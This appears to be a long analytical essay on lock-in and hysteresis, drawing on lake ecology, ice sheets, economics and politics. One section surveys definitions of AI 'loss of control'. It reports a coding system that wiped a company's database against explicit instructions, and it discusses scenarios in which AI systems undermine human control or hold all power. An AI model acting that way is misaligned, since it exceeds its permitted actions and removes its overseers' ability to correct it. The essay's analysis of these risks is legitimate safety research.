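Most discussions of lock-in concern societies, where the obstacle to reversal is often other people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", which resembles the lower rows of the table. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this description because applying it requires first deciding whose abilities count. This is especially hard to decide for beings designed to dislike certain changes. For example, it is unclear whether an AI system built never to want a new constitution is unable to adopt one or merely unwilling.

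Their own definition, which matches the one given earlier, uses probability instead. It requires notable uncertainty about the long-run outcome before the event and significantly less after it. The probability is meant to be what an extremely well-informed observer would predict after watching millions of civilisations like ours. It does not have to reach zero, and the feature does not have to last for ever. They count a lock-in of the values of everyone powerful even if it ends after millions of years, for instance because aliens arrive. A metastable state with a long enough escape time therefore qualifies.

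MacAskill calls this the best definition available and adds an argument against definitions like Ord's. Suppose that a small group controls a society and keeps it the same indefinitely. The rulers could reform it at any time, but they never do. If lock-in means that change is impossible, this society is not locked in, yet MacAskill thinks the term should cover such cases as central examples.

The classification handles this case if one applies it to each actor separately. The change is practically irreversible for the rulers' opponents, who want to reverse it but lack the means. The rulers have the means but no motive. But MacAskill also imagines a dictatorship that designs its citizens to approve of it. Then nobody has a motive, and the definition of practical irreversibility applies trivially, as it would to a good law that everyone is happy to keep. To distinguish such cases, one has to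 ask what would happen if someone came to want a change.

That question also bears on a weakness that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit in their definition. The definition does not distinguish a person who rashly fixes society in the form they currently prefer from a society that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so. The probability of change may be equally low in both cases, but the reflective society could still act on a good new argument.

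A change that is hard to reverse may still be very likely to be reversed. A murky lake with a distant reversal threshold is one example, if a rich and determined authority has committed to restoring it. An outcome can also be locked in without any lasting state. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's system of government might change many times, yet who won could still shape everything that followed. Hysteresis is the wrong model here because there is no earlier condition to restore and no reversal threshold to look for.

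MacAskill also points out that lock-in has no exact starting point, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. He therefore prefers the broader idea of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. This idea is reasonable for deciding which events matter most, but less useful to someone who wants to undo a particular event and needs to know what would reverse it and who could do so.

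### What "loss of control" over AI leaves open

Writers on AI safety use "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, but disagree about whether the term implies irreversibility. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that this definition already covers some real cases, such as a coding system that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. People easily regained control of that system.

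The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, set a stricter standard, requiring AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps that phrase and covers both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it. Whether there is a clear path depends on what people know at the time. For example, the lake managers who had tried only nutrient cuts had no clear path to clear water until somebody thought of removing the fish.

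The current International AI Safety Report uses a different test, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition and bases its response planning on the distinction between the two. This is an improvement because the two cases require different preparations. People can set aside money, equipment and authority in advance if regaining control would be extremely costly, but if it would be impossible, all the effort has to go into prevention.

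But whether reversal is impossible still depends on who would do the reversing. Suppose AI systems held all military and economic power and humans survived without any. Humans could not take control back, so for them the change would be practically irreversible. It would be strictly irreversible only if the AI systems could not hand control back either. If they could but never would, they would be in the same position as MacAskill's rulers. Although the distinction may matter little to the people living through a loss of control, most imagined cases short of extinction are at most practically irreversible by this standard.

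Apollo Research divides loss of control into three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction. To build the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted some existing definition of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and 4 of those ended in human extinction.

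The scale has two dimensions, severity and persistence. Persistence is narrower than irreversibility and means the difficulty of stopping the AI system and the harmful process it has started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. An engineered pandemic that authorities eventually contained would therefore count as bounded, although the deaths it caused could not be reversed. It could be possible to regain control of a system without being able to restore what it destroyed, or the reverse.

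The scenarios' positions are also weaker evidence than the graph suggests. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both dimensions because they considered the two nearly equivalent for these 12 cases. The graph therefore cannot show a mild loss of control that lasts for ever or a terrible one that ends in a week. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome is so uncertain. This omission matters because people could permanently lose control of their future and still be alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* explicitly allows for this, including dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity among the outcomes for its "impossible" cases.

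*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. The definitions above all concern control over AI systems, which suggests that the remedy is to stop or recapture the systems. But if AI systems wrecked the institutions and infrastructure through which people govern themselves, switching the systems off would end the disruption and still leave nobody in charge. As with the lake that stays murky at zero input, removing the cause would not reverse the change. People would first have to rebuild the means of governing.

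## How good is the evidence that ecosystems behave this way?

The worked examples so far assume that a lake's response to nutrients folds back on itself. Ecologists have disagreed for fifty years about how many real ecosystems have such a fold. In 1974 Sutherland, who studied the animals that settle on underwater surfaces, concluded that "multiple stable points are an undeniable reality". Paige and colleagues recount that Sutherland could not replicate the results.

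Paige and colleagues also describe how to demonstrate alternative stable states. Researchers would hold every outside condition constant, start the system with different population sizes, and show that it settles into different lasting states. To demonstrate hysteresis as well, they would have to change a driver, change it back, and show that the system returns by a different path. Hardly anyone can run these experiments on a whole forest or reef, so most of the evidence is weaker.

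### Hints from field records

Scheffer and Carpenter list three patterns in field data that hint at alternative stable states. One is a sudden jump over time, such as the shift that many North Pacific populations seemed to make in the 1970s. But the driver may have jumped too, the system may have a steep response without a fold, or the jump may be part of a cycle. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, point out that in longer records the Pacific shift looks like part of a regular, slow oscillation.

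Another hint is that places with similar conditions fall into distinct groups. In 158 Dutch ditches, the cover of floating plants clustered around two levels. Satellite images show a similar pattern in tree cover in tropical regions with intermediate rainfall, where most land is either open savanna or closed forest. The usual explanation is that fire keeps savanna open, while dense forest shades out the grass that carries fire. Critics reply that savanna and forest sites may differ in ways that rainfall records do not capture.

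The third hint is that two separate curves describe the response to one driver better than a single curve. For example, lakes dominated by cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria often called blue-green algae) are murkier at a given phosphorus level than lakes dominated by other algae. The same alternative explanations apply here. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that field patterns can give good indications but "can never be conclusive". The absence of such patterns doesn't prove much either, because statistical tests for clustering often miss real clusters in small data sets.

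The second and third hints come from comparing many places instead of watching one place over a long time. Paige and colleagues explain that this works only if the places share the same conditions, some of them lie in each basin of attraction, and every place has had time to settle. Coral reefs probably fail the last condition. Storms and other disturbances hit them often and they recover slowly, so a reef covered in seaweed may be in a second stable state or partway back to coral.

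Even a closely watched lake may not show every sign of a shift between alternative stable states. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, a study of Lake Sanabria in Spain, lists five signs: an abrupt change, positive feedback, a driver that changed only gradually, clustering into two groups, and hysteresis. Lake Sanabria shows some of them if one assumes that the driver is the time the lake takes to renew its water. The clustering is only beginning to appear, and a proper test of hysteresis would need a longer record in which wet and dry periods alternate.

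### How a fast driver imitates hysteresis

A system can trace a loop even if it has only one stable state. Suppose a lake has no nutrient recycling, so that in the minimal model (with *b* = 1 and *r* = 0) its equilibrium murkiness equals its load. The load rises from 0 to 1, by 0.1 per unit of time, and then falls at the same rate. Murkiness lags behind the load because the lake takes time to respond, so it is 0.40 when the load passes 0.50 on the way up and 0.60 when the load passes 0.50 on the way down.

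In this lake the gap between the two paths is 2*v*/*b*², where *v* is the speed at which the load changes. If the load changes ten times more slowly, the two values are 0.49 and 0.51, and the loop almost disappears. In a lake with a fold, the loop also narrows as the load changes more slowly, but it never closes. Researchers who can repeat an experiment at different speeds can therefore tell the two kinds of lake apart.

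Garnier, Hulot and Petchey (2020) ran this comparison on the minimal model in *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*. They moved the load from 0 to 1 and back, either quickly, in 200 steps, or slowly, in 20,000. When the switch was too gentle to produce a fold (*p* below about 4), the slow runs showed no measurable hysteresis. The fast runs still showed a hysteresis loop, which widened as the feedback grew stronger. So a loop that widens with stronger feedback does not prove that there is a fold.

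In the simulations of Lake Mendota that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) described, most improvements in water quality lagged behind the phosphorus cuts for the first 40 to 50 years. A plot of water quality against phosphorus input over that period would show a loop whether or not the lake had two stable states. Researchers can't rerun a real lake's history more slowly to test whether the lag alone caused such a loop.

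### What experiments have found

Schröder and colleagues searched for experiments that could directly test for alternative stable states and found 35. They accepted four designs: moving a driver up and down, disturbing a system to see whether it recovered, starting copies of a system from different conditions, and treating copies identically to see whether they ended up in different states by chance.

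A state also had to last until every individual present at the start had died and been replaced. This rule matters because a bed of mussels or a stand of trees can persist for decades just by its members staying alive. Fourteen of the 35 experiments were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short.

| Experiments | Found alternative stable states | Found none | Could not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
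| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 13 | 8 | 14 |

Alternative stable states therefore exist, but they are not universal. Laboratory experiments found them more often than field experiments did, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time if both kinds of experiment were equally likely to find them. Schröder and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Laboratory experiments mostly used small organisms that reproduce quickly, while field experiments often used long-lived ones. Laboratory communities are also artificial, and constant conditions may preserve states that weather and other disturbances would destroy in nature. Or it may just be harder to run a good test in the field.

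The successful field tests included Arctic salt marshes where geese had grazed the plants heavily. None of the three conclusive marine experiments found alternative stable states. Only two of the 35 experiments involved whole ecosystems, both of them shallow lakes, which are the theory's standard example. One found no alternative stable states, and the other did not qualify as a proper test.

Direct evidence of hysteresis was scarcer still. Only one experiment, on baker's yeast, had conclusively shown different thresholds when a driver was moved forward and then back. Garnier and colleagues cite a later yeast experiment that also showed hysteresis. The feedback there was that yeast grow better in denser populations, so a population that becomes too sparse keeps shrinking.

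Garnier and colleagues went further and varied the strength of the feedback. They filled 30 glass jars with two species of bacteria, two single-celled species that eat bacteria, and a predator. The organisms use up oxygen, and the amount of oxygen affects their metabolism and how fast they feed. In an open jar, outside air soon replaces the oxygen, so the organisms have little effect on its level. A stopper makes their effect much stronger. They used five levels of air exchange, with six jars at each. They warmed all the jars from 15 to 25 °C over 30 days, waited a week, and cooled them at the same rate.

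For each jar, they measured the average difference between the warming and cooling paths at the same temperature. For total biomass, this difference tended to be larger in jars with stronger feedback, but the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). For oxygen, the jars varied too much to establish an effect (*p* = 0.11). Stronger feedback did not clearly increase the number of distinct states.

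These results agree with the theory but do not show a fold. The researchers warmed the jars at only one speed, so they could not rule out a lag. Species also died out in some jars, and an extinct species cannot return to a closed jar at any temperature. Part of the difference between the paths may therefore come from an absorbing state, which has no reversal threshold.

Newer work has not removed the need for such experiments. *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis* fits a model to oxygen levels in the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants, to which researchers had added different amounts of protein. The hysteresis loops ran clockwise at low doses and anticlockwise at high ones. A loop in the minimal lake model can run in only one direction, so a fold of that kind cannot explain both results. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey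 data*, look for ways to use field surveys because experiments take so long, but still call controlled experiments the "gold standard".

### Lakes that people polluted and then cleaned

Lake Veluwe is probably the best-documented case of a lake that collapsed and then recovered. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, report that the plants lost their dominance when the water contained more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, and regained it only below 0.10.

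This is much better evidence than a single collapse, but it still comes from one collapse and recovery in one lake. Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect. They also think the lake's present clarity depends heavily on stoneworts, a kind of bottom-growing algae, and on zebra mussels, which filter the water. Phosphorus was therefore not the only factor, and some of the gap between 0.20 and 0.10 may reflect other changes or the time plants need to recolonise a lake.

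Shagawa Lake, which still had not recovered long after its treatment plant opened, is weaker evidence. In *A Six-Year Water, Phosphorus, and Nitrogen Budget for Shagawa Lake, Minnesota*, Malueg, Larsen and colleagues (1975) measured what entered and left the lake before the plant opened. Sewage from the town of Ely supplied only 2 per cent of the lake's water but about 80 per cent of its phosphorus. On average, the lake retained 30 per cent of the phosphorus that entered it.

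In *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, an entry in a database of ecological thresholds, Meyers rates the lake's shift as "demonstrated" and notes that the lake still had oxygen-starved water in 1981. But the entry gives no phosphorus level for the change in either direction, so it documents a delayed recovery rather than hysteresis.

A more recent case has the opposite gap. *The recovery of a shallow lake within an agricultural landscape of Minnesota* (Perleberg, Anderson and Streitz, 2023) describes how Lake Shaokatan "flipped" out of a murky state with few plants after managers reduced summer phosphorus to the local standard of 0.09 milligrams per litre. The abrupt recovery fits the theory, but showing hysteresis would also require knowing the phosphorus level at which the lake had turned murky decades earlier.

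Fish removal tests for a second state more directly, because the nutrient input can stay the same. Scheffer and Carpenter cite gravel pits in one part of England that had stayed either clear or murky for decades, depending on how people had dug them. When managers temporarily reduced the fish in one murky pit, it became clear and remained so. In contrast, Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear and full of plants for six years after a similar treatment but then began to turn murky again, so five years of monitoring would not have revealed the reversal.

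### Thresholds that pooled data do not show

Case studies can mislead if researchers mostly write up the dramatic cases. In 2020 a team of ecologists tried to avoid this by pooling 36 meta-analyses, which together contained 4,601 measured effects. Each meta-analysis combined many studies of one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of predators. Most of the original researchers had not been looking for thresholds, so they had no reason to favour studies that found one.

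The size of the response changed with the strength of the pressure in 23 of the 36 meta-analyses. A gradual response would give the same result, so the team also examined the spread of the responses, which should widen once the pressure is strong enough to push some systems over a threshold but not others. The spread changed significantly in eight meta-analyses. In three of these it widened only at the most extreme pressure, and in two it narrowed.

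That left three of the 36 cases looking like thresholds: the effects of land use on mammal numbers, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. The responses did not cluster into two groups in any of the 36 cases. The team concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that managers can use as limits.

The team's tests on artificial data make the result harder to interpret. Its methods worked well on clean data with a known threshold, but even moderate noise made the threshold undetectable, and the test for clustering failed first.

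In the worked example, at a load of 0.50, the clear state has a murkiness of 0.50 and the murky state 1.45. Suppose a large group of lakes is split evenly between the two states, and measurement error and local differences scatter their measured murkiness around these two values. Two equal bell-shaped groups merge into a single hump when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. Here the centres are 0.95 apart, so a standard deviation of 0.50 is enough to hide the two groups, even though every lake has a fold.

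Differences between the lakes' thresholds have a similar effect. If a hundred lakes each tip abruptly, but at different loads between 0.4 and 0.9, their average murkiness rises in a hundred small steps that look like a smooth slope. Real lakes probably do have different thresholds. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* calculates them with a detailed lake model, and they vary with the type of lake.

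Four other researchers replied in 2021 that the pooled analysis did not invalidate the evidence for thresholds in particular ecosystems, because pooling is likely to hide them. They added that people who know a threshold may exist tend to act more cautiously, even if they do not know where it is. The original team agreed that thresholds exist but answered that a list of positive cases cannot show how common thresholds are, because researchers who look for one and find none will struggle to publish. The team also warned that limits tend to become targets, as when fishery managers set quotas at the top of scientists' recommended range.

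The original team makes the stronger case about how common thresholds are, and its critics about what any one ecosystem will do. We can learn little about hysteresis from either argument, because most of the pooled effects compare a disturbed system with an undisturbed one and do not show what happens when people remove the pressure.

### A test on 902 shallow lakes

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, tested the theory in shallow lakes, the ecosystems most closely associated with it. They collected data from 780 lakes in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States, all with an average depth of less than 3 metres. For each lake, they compared the nutrients in the water with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae, using both single summers and averages of up to five years.

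Averaging removes much of the variation from year to year, so the averages should lie closer to a single line if all lakes follow one. If lakes have two states, averaging should separate the states more clearly, and no single line will fit well. Davidson and colleagues used three tests: how much of the variation in algae a single line explained, whether the errors around that line fell into two groups, and whether the amounts of algae did. In simulated data, the tests distinguished lakes with two states from lakes with one.

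The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes with one state. The fit improved with averaging, and with five-year averages phosphorus alone explained 83 per cent of the variation in algae. Neither the errors nor the amounts of algae split into two groups. This is serious evidence against the theory, which implies that lakes with between roughly 50 and 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre should be either clear or murky, with few in between.

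The figure of 83 per cent is less impressive than it seems, though, because only 99 of the 902 lakes had enough data for a five-year average. Phosphorus explained 44 per cent of the variation in single summers across all 902 lakes, 70 per cent in single summers across those 99, and 83 per cent in their five-year averages. Narrowing the set of lakes therefore accounts for 26 points of the rise from 44 to 83 per cent, and averaging for only 13.

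The simulated states were also far apart. In the main simulation, a lake with the average nitrogen level of 1.6 milligrams per litre had about 64 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre in one state and 242 in the other. The tests can evidently detect a nearly fourfold difference, but smaller ones would be harder to see.

The choice of driver matters more. Davidson and colleagues measured the nutrients in the water rather than the external load. Total phosphorus includes the phosphorus inside the algae, and in a murky lake the sediment releases more into the water. In the minimal model, *x* stands for the nutrients held in algae, so a plot of algae against those nutrients is a straight line in both states, even though the curve of algae against external load folds. Shagawa Lake could have stayed close to Davidson's line while it failed to recover, because the phosphorus in its water also stayed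 high.

The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that a lake can have two different levels of algae at the same phosphorus concentration. It is much weaker evidence about how a particular lake will respond when people reduce its phosphorus input. The study also measured algae, whereas the clearest hysteresis in Lake Veluwe was in the plants.

Davidson and colleagues doubt that the feedbacks by which plants and algae each improve their own conditions are strong enough to keep a lake in the same state for long when nutrients change. They point out that where managers removed fish without also reducing nutrients, lakes typically turned murky again within five to ten years. Fish and plants can take 10 to 15 years to respond to lower nutrients, which would look like hysteresis in a short record. But that lag is also longer than the study's five-year averages, so the averages cannot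 show which state such a lake will settle in.

Lake sediment records change over longer periods. In a conference abstract, Davidson and Sayer report that in three shallow lakes, decades of gradual biological change preceded the loss of the plants, with no clear sign of a sudden shift. Gradual change before a collapse is compatible with a fold, but the lack of a visible jump counts against one. Three lakes are a small sample, and a layer of sediment can combine events that were several years apart.

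Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the 2023 study. *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* (Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024) reported similarly regular patterns, but five of its eight authors also worked on the 2023 study, so it is not independent confirmation. The review *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (October 2026) still counts shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates for alternative stable states. It says that whether a lake has them may depend on its depth profile, how its water circulates, and how much conditions fluctuate. It also cites proposals for more than two states, since different plants, algae or cyanobacteria may each maintain their own dominance.

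### An ice sheet in a computer

Ice sheets are too large and slow for experiments, but their physics is better understood than the ecology of a lake. In 2020 Julius Garbe and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a simulation of the Antarctic ice sheet under rising and falling temperatures. They changed the temperature by only one degree every 10,000 years, so that the ice could almost keep up. They also checked for lag by holding the temperature at fixed levels until the ice settled, which nobody can do with a real lake.

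In the simulation, about 2 °C of global warming above pre-industrial levels commits West Antarctica to partial collapse. Much of the ice there rests on ground that is below sea level and slopes downwards inland. As the ice edge retreats into deeper water, it becomes thicker and loses ice to the ocean faster. Between 6 and 9 °C of warming, Antarctica loses more than 70 per cent of its present ice, mainly through the same feedback between melting and surface height as in Greenland.

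The West Antarctic ice sheet does not regrow to its present extent until the temperature is at least 1 °C below the pre-industrial level. The thresholds for loss and regrowth are therefore about 3 °C apart, with the pre-industrial temperature between them.

This is strong evidence that the known physics can produce hysteresis, and lag is an unlikely explanation because the warming was slow. It is weaker evidence for the exact temperatures, which depend on how the model represents melting, snowfall and the flow of ice. No one has observed an ice sheet shrink as the climate warmed and then regrow as it cooled.

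### What a borrower of the model has to show

Ecologists disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. Scheffer and Carpenter think it would be remarkable, given the theory, if ecosystems did not have alternative stable states. They suggest that researchers might try to prove that a system has only one stable state, since people who wrongly assume it does may pollute a lake believing they can easily clean it. Schröder and colleagues place the burden on whoever claims that a particular system has more than one.

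The first position is reasonable for someone deciding whether to take a risk, because a mistake could be hard to undo. The second is reasonable for someone explaining why a law, a market or a habit has not changed back, because evidence from lakes cannot establish how those systems work. Even among ecosystems, only three of nine conclusive field experiments found alternative stable states.

Anyone borrowing the model can at least rule it out easily when nobody can identify a positive feedback loop. Paige and colleagues cite a 2003 mathematical proof that, in models of the usual kind, a system without such a loop cannot have two separate equilibria. Finding a loop is not enough for the model to apply, because the loop's gain must also exceed 1.

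Anyone who borrows this model then needs a driver that the system does not itself control, and a record of what happened when that driver returned toward its earlier level. The record must be long compared with the time the system takes to respond. Without such a record, a sudden change followed by a slow recovery is no better evidence of hysteresis than the record of Shagawa Lake.

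## What makes laws, markets and political regimes harder to undo than to set up?

People often call a law, an industry or a government "locked in" without saying what makes it hard to undo. One possible cause, as in the lake models, is a feedback loop with a gain above 1, but institutions can also resist reversal without one. People may have spent money they can't get back, be waiting for others to act first, or be afraid to say what they want. Voting rules may also make repeal harder than enactment.

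### Money that nobody can get back

An owner who closes a factory does not recover the money spent building it. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed how sunk costs make a firm's behaviour depend on its history.

Suppose a firm can make one unit of a product each year at a running cost of *w*. Entering the market costs *k*, leaving it costs *l*, and the yearly interest rate is *ρ*. If the firm expects today's price to last for ever, it enters when the price exceeds *w* + *ρk*, because the price must cover the running cost and the interest on the entry cost. Once the firm has spent *k*, that money no longer affects whether it should stay open. It leaves only when the price falls below *w* − *ρl*, because staying open delays paying *l* and saves the interest on it.

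If *w* is 1, *k* is 4, *l* is 0 and interest is 2.5 per cent, the firm enters above 1.10 and leaves below 1.00. Uncertainty raises the entry price and lowers the exit price. A firm that enters at 1.10 may regret the expense if the price then drops, so it is better off waiting for a higher price. A firm that closes must pay *k* again to return if the price recovers, so it puts up with losses for a while before closing. If the price typically moves by 10 per cent a year at random, Dixit's equations give an entry price of 1.47 and an exit price of 0.77, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.70.

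Dixit found that even small sunk costs matter. With an entry cost of 0.4, the entry and exit prices would be 1.01 and 1.00 in a steady market, but they are about 1.17 and 0.87 in the uncertain one. This fits the behaviour that Dixit (1992) set out to explain in *Investment and Hysteresis*, where firms wait until prices are well above their costs before investing and stay in business through long periods of operating losses.

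At a price between the two triggers, open firms stay open and closed firms stay closed, so this is hysteresis in the full sense. But there is no feedback loop, so one firm's entry does not set off a runaway change, and anyone willing to cover the cost of switching can get a firm to open or close at once. If a government subsidises factories for a few years, they may stay open after the subsidy ends unless the government pays to close them. Because that cost is limited, it is a much weaker obstacle than the feedback in a murky lake, which counteracts every small improvement.

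### Unemployment that outlasts a recession

Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers made the word "hysteresis" common in labour economics in 1986, when they tried to explain why European unemployment had risen in the 1970s and then stayed high. In their simplest model, workers who still have jobs bargain over wages and ask for as much as they can get without losing those jobs. People who have already lost their jobs have no say. Employment then tends to stay wherever it was last year:

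employment this year = employment last year + surprise

If an unexpected slump cuts employment from 100 to 95, the remaining workers bargain for wages that keep only 95 people employed, so employment stays at 95 after the slump ends.

Employment in this model depends on its history and can settle at any level, but undoing a slump takes no larger push than causing it. A pleasant surprise of 5 brings employment back to 100. Supercooled water, which Abrams and colleagues mention next to lasting unemployment, is a poor comparison for this model because water has two states and two thresholds. It can stay liquid below 0 °C, although ice melts at exactly 0 °C.

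The evidence since then is mixed. In 2015 Blanchard and Summers, with Eugenio Cerutti, examined 122 recessions in rich countries and found that output stayed below its earlier trend after about two-thirds of them. The recessions may not have caused this, since a financial crisis, for example, could have caused both the recession and the slow growth that followed. In a 2019 study, Danny Yagan compared American workers from different places. He found that for each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose in 2007–09, working-age people were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015.

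Unemployment rates have recovered better than the 1986 model implies. The euro area's rate peaked at about 12 per cent in 2013 and was below 7 per cent a decade later. The American rate reached almost 15 per cent in April 2020 and was back at 3.5 per cent in 2022. These recoveries are compatible with findings of lasting harm, because someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Recessions do seem to cause lasting harm to some workers and places, but such slow or incomplete recovery does not show that an economy has two stable levels of unemployment.

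### Waiting for other people

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two other rioters takes the place of the person who needs one, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

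The same idea can describe a new technology or a social norm. Suppose each person adopts it when *x* + *s* exceeds a personal threshold, where *x* is the share of people who have already adopted and *s* is an incentive, such as a subsidy. A negative *s* is a penalty. If the thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, adoption holds steady when

x = Φ((x + s − 0.5) / 0.1),

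where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

With no incentive, a society that starts without the practice stays without it. At an incentive of 0.20, about one person in 700 adopts it, and at 0.28 fewer than 3 per cent do. At about 0.29, adoption reaches 5 per cent and each new adopter brings in at least one more, so adoption rises to nearly 100 per cent. If the government then withdraws the incentive, almost everyone keeps up the practice because almost everyone else does. Adoption collapses only when a penalty lowers *s* to about −0.29.

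If *s* = 0 under ordinary conditions, those conditions lie midway between the thresholds, so reversing the change takes a push as large as the one that started it. Reversal may still be harder politically, because the original subsidy went to a few early adopters, while the penalty would fall on nearly the whole population.

These results depend on people having fairly similar thresholds. The gain's maximum, at the peak of the bell curve, is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, or 4 in this example. If the standard deviation is above 0.4, the gain never reaches 1 and there is no fold. With a standard deviation of 0.5, for instance, an incentive of 0.29 raises adoption from 50 to 92 per cent, and adoption drops back to 50 per cent when the incentive ends. Laboratory groups have tipped roughly as Granovetter described, but hardly anyone has measured how thresholds vary across a whole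 society.

Real feedback loops may also fail to run backwards. Abrams and colleagues describe how sales of electric cars encourage charging stations, better models and cheaper batteries, which attract more buyers. If sales fell, some charging stations would close, but engineers would still know how to make cheap batteries. Widespread use of electric cars would then persist partly because of that knowledge, and only partly because people copy one another.

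Coordination does create true alternative stable states, but it is also the easiest kind of barrier to cross for someone who can move everybody at once. No Swedish driver could safely switch from the left side of the road to the right alone, but the government moved all traffic across on a single morning in September 1967. In the model, when *s* is 0, the boundary between the two basins is at 50 per cent adoption, so an order is enough, without any lasting penalty, if clearly more than half of the people obey it on the same day.

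### Regimes that people support only in public

The economist Timur Kuran applied thresholds to dictatorships, where people have good reason to hide what they think. He calls this preference falsification. Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending to support the regime against the danger of opposing it openly, and the danger shrinks as more people speak out. A person's threshold is the share of the population that must openly oppose the regime before speaking out becomes the better choice.

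Kuran's 1991 article on the East European revolutions, *Now Out of Never*, uses an example with ten people, each of whom joins the open opposition once it reaches a certain share of the group. Their thresholds, in per cent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person always opposes the regime, but that brings opposition to only 10 per cent, so nobody else joins. If a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, they join and bring opposition to 20 per cent. The third person then joins, and the process continues until nine of the ten are in opposition.

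If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same bad experience would have produced only two opponents. Before that experience, the two societies would look the same to an outsider, with one dissident and nine apparent supporters.

The example also shows hysteresis. If the second person's threshold went back up to 20 after the revolution, the old regime would not return, because nine people would already be in opposition. To restore it, somebody would have to frighten several people at once.

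After the fall of the East German government, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Kuran reports that 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. People usually exaggerate how well they foresaw events, so the surprise was probably even greater than the poll suggests.

The threshold theory of revolution predicts that revolutions will surprise people, but their surprise is weak evidence for the theory because other theories could also explain it. A harder problem is that nobody can measure the thresholds beforehand, so an observer can fit some set of them to almost any outcome. The theory also assumes that the danger of protesting depends mainly on how many people protest, when it depends just as much on whether soldiers will shoot. Soldiers shot protesters in Beijing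 in June 1989 but not in Leipzig that October. A regime that replaced its police and soldiers with AI would change that part of the risk.

Still, the mechanism is a true feedback loop, since each open opponent makes it safer for the next to speak out. A hated regime that rests on fear can be in a real stable state that one small incident could end. Observers can infer very little from its long record of calm about how easily it could fall. The same is true of its successor, because people who liked the old order now have a reason to keep quiet.

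### When repeal needs more votes than enactment

A voting rule can make a law harder to repeal than to pass, even without any feedback. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, all of whom vote, a majority of 51 passes a law, along with a provision that repealing either the law or the provision itself takes at least 67 votes. After the next election, 66 members want to repeal the law. It stays, although the majority against it is much larger than the majority that passed it.

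One can treat the number of members who favour the law as the driver. If enactment takes *e* votes and repeal takes *r* votes out of *N*, the law passes when its supporters reach *e* and is repealed when they drop to *N* − *r*. The gap between these two thresholds is *e* + *r* − *N*.

| Votes to enact | Votes to repeal | Law passes when supporters reach | Law falls when supporters drop to | Gap |
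|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| 51 | 67 | 51 | 33 | 18 |
| 67 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 34 |
| 51 | Repeal forbidden | 51 | Never | Unlimited |

The rule that treats both directions equally has the widest finite gap. When passing and repealing a law each take 67 votes, a parliament has to move 17 votes from an even split to pass it and 17 votes the other way to repeal it, which makes all change difficult. The rule in the second row makes repeal harder than enactment, because one vote beyond an even split is enough to enact a law and 17 are needed to repeal it.

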